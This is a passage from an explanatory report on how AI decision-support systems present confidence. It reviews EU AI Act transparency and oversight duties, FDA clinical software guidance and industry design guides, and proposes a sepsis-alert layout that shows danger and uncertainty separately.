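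| Reserve red and amber for alarms | Some people may have rejected a correct email reply because it had a red light | Mostly convention |

Experiments have directly changed at least one rule. The medical standard used to recommend short melodies as alarm sounds. The 2020 amendment added sounds that suggest what the alarm is about, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem or a rattling pill bottle for a drug pump. The Johner Institute reports that these sounds were clearly better than the melodies in user tests.

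### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating confidence signals. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, a label the Act gives to types of system rather than individual cases. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed areas such as policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to targeting software such as Maven.

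Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. A developer could put these figures in a manual that operators don't consult while making a decision. The figures would also describe the system's overall record, and the flight instructors were helped less by knowing an aid's overall reliability than by seeing a live confidence display.

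Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The aim is sound, but a company might try to achieve it with a training slide or a permanent banner. Li and colleagues found that such general warnings can make people reject right advice as well as wrong advice. A better test of compliance would be whether operators reject the system's wrong outputs more often than its right ones.

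When AI identifies someone from a distance, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control. The second check adds little if it relies on the same image as the first, as with the Detroit line-up.

### US guidance on clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but a 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians. The FDA's current guidance on which programs qualify is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so an AI that reads X-rays remains a medical device.

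According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), exempt software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The luggage-screening experiment supports making advice checkable, because people used an aid better when it showed them where to look. But clinicians who can check advice may still follow it when it is wrong, as many participants did in the prescribing experiment with links to a drug reference.

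The FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A separate confidence signal is more useful when software gives only one recommendation, because the doctor has no list of options that might show a close second choice. But the legal condition concerns the reasons for the advice, and a program could explain those fully without stating its level of confidence.

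Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner nevertheless presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

### Advice from technology companies

Technology companies give more practical advice about confidence, mainly for consumer products. Google's People + AI Guidebook advises designers to test whether a confidence display helps users, and to consider leaving it out if it might mislead or distract them. Apple's Human Interface Guidelines recommend translating confidence into advice people can act on, such as that now is a good time to buy a plane ticket. They reserve numbers for situations where people expect statistics, such as weather forecasts.

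Google's advice to test fits the evidence, since confidence scores helped in some experiments and made no detectable difference in others. Apple's approach works when everyone would act at the same level of confidence. It is riskier in a hospital, because the software company would choose the cut-off, as it does with risk bands, and a doctor who saw only "treat now" could not tell how close the decision was.

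None of these laws or guides specifies where a confidence score must appear. A developer could put it beside the advice, in a tooltip or in a log, and in many cases could leave it out. By contrast, the FAA's guide specifies where pilots should see a warning that they are about to hit the ground.

### Showing danger and doubt separately

Existing alarm rules can account for confidence by including it in the priority, as the rationale for the medical standard allows. This makes sense for deciding whether to interrupt someone, because that decision depends on both the harm and its probability. Suppose one alert has a 5% chance of preventing a 100-point harm, and another has a 90% chance of preventing a 5-point harm. Their expected benefits are 5 and 4.5 points, so they should get about the same priority.

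The operator should respond to the two alerts differently, though, quickly checking whether the first danger is real but simply fixing the second problem, which is small and almost certainly exists. If both appeared as the same amber badge, a nurse would have to open each one to tell them apart. Software could therefore combine harm, time and probability to decide how forcefully to interrupt, then show the danger and the uncertainty separately.

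A sepsis alert on a hospital ward might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and time | "Possible sepsis. Review within 15 minutes." | The ward's usual alarm colour and sound |
| Confidence | "About 3 in 10 alerts like this are correct." | Plain text directly below, in a neutral colour |
| What to check | "Raised heart rate and temperature." | A link to the readings |
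| What the AI could not assess | "No blood test since yesterday." | A visible mark instead of a blank space |

Nobody has tested this exact layout, but most of its parts have some support. The confidence line is next to the advice it qualifies, as in the better version of the rifle-mounted aid. It is also a separate sentence, because the US intelligence directive requires likelihood and confidence to be stated separately. The link makes the alert easier to check, and the last line prevents staff from reading missing data as good news.

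The neutral colour matters because traffic-light colours mean different things in alarms and in AI interfaces. ISO (1992), an early medical alarm standard, used red for emergencies and yellow for less urgent problems. The plant and animal identifier described earlier used red for low confidence and green for high confidence. On a hospital screen, that scheme would show a doubtful minor finding in red, like an emergency, and a confident finding of cancer in green, like an all-clear. In a cockpit, it could also conflict with the FAA's limits on red and amber.

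Extra lines take time to read, so this layout would be wrong for some alerts. A pilot who hears "pull up" should do so without stopping to consider a probability. When the operator has only seconds and no way to check, the designer has to account for uncertainty in advance by setting the threshold at which the warning sounds. The system can still log its confidence so that engineers can later compare it with what happened and adjust the threshold.
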